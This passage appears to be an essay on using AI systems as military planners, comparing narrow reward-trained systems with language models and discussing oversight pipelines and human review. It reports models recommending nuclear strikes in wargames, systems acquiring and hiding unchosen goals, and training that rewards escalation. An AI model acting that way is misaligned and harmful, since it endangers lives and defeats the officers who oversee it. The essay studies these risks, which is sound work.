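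The opposite view is that a system with a narrow job and a written reward is safer than a language model with wide knowledge. A program trained only to assign interceptors to incoming missiles can't order a raid on a port, because raids aren't among its possible actions. It also usually gives the same answer to the same question, whereas the language models in Jensen and colleagues' tests often did not. If it fails, engineers can compare what it did with the reward they wrote.

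A language model's grasp of norms is also less reliable in a war than in Thorstad's conversation about cancer. Touchent found models that launched nuclear weapons in a game they were already winning, after an instruction that didn't mention the harm. League and Dawson suspect that models sometimes recite history instead of reasoning about the situation in front of them. They propose starting with an exact historical crisis and changing it gradually to see when a model departs from the record. A planner that recited history would apply the norms of an old war to a new one, and serious crises are usually new in some respect.

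The language of the order could matter too. League and Dawson cite a study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which found that models give answers more favourable to a government when asked in the language of a country that tightly controls its press. The study didn't concern military decisions. But if two allied headquarters gave the same order in different languages, they couldn't assume that their models would fill its gaps the same way.

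Letting a planner interpret an order is useful only if it interprets the order well. League and Dawson recall an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android Data beats a master of a strategy game by playing for an endless stalemate instead of a win. A commander might be glad or furious if a planner interpreted "win" as "don't lose", but would want to know about that interpretation before the war began.

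A learned objective can't be inspected, so testing is the only way to find out what it is. Thorstad grants that advanced systems are hard to interpret, and that one with bad goals may have reason to hide them. To be 95 percent confident that a planner recommends a needless nuclear strike in fewer than 1 crisis in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent test crises with no such recommendation. The test crises would also have to resemble real ones, and the planner would have to behave the same way outside testing.

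A language model is probably safer than a system trained only to win when the task is to interpret a short, incomplete order, because the system trained only to win has no reason to supply the missing limits. A written objective that counts every loss is better than either for ranking thousands of plans, because people can read it, argue about it and correct it. A system trained by reinforcement on a success-only reward combines the weaknesses of both approaches, since it inherits the reward's omissions and may also acquire a goal that nobody chose. Further training can give a language model the same problems. If a ministry trained a cautious model to win wargames under rules like Payne's, which give territory to the side with the more extreme move, it would be rewarding the model for escalation.

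Many designs will combine a language model with a formula, and the order of the steps matters. If the language model drafts plans and a formula that counts only success ranks them, the formula will pick a reckless plan even if only one draft in a hundred is reckless. It is safer to rank the plans with a formula that counts full costs and then have the language model review the top one. That check fails if the software submits the next plan after each rejection. Suppose the model rejects a needlessly dangerous plan 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent. If the software submits 50 such plans in turn, the chance that the model approves one is over 99 percent. If the software stops at the first rejection and refers the matter to officers, the chance is 10 percent.

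The officers then need time to think. Renic cites a 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. He wants armed forces to leave people time to weigh the political, legal and moral questions in decisions about the use of force. He accepts that this makes the process less efficient, but it lets people improvise when something happens that the software can't handle.
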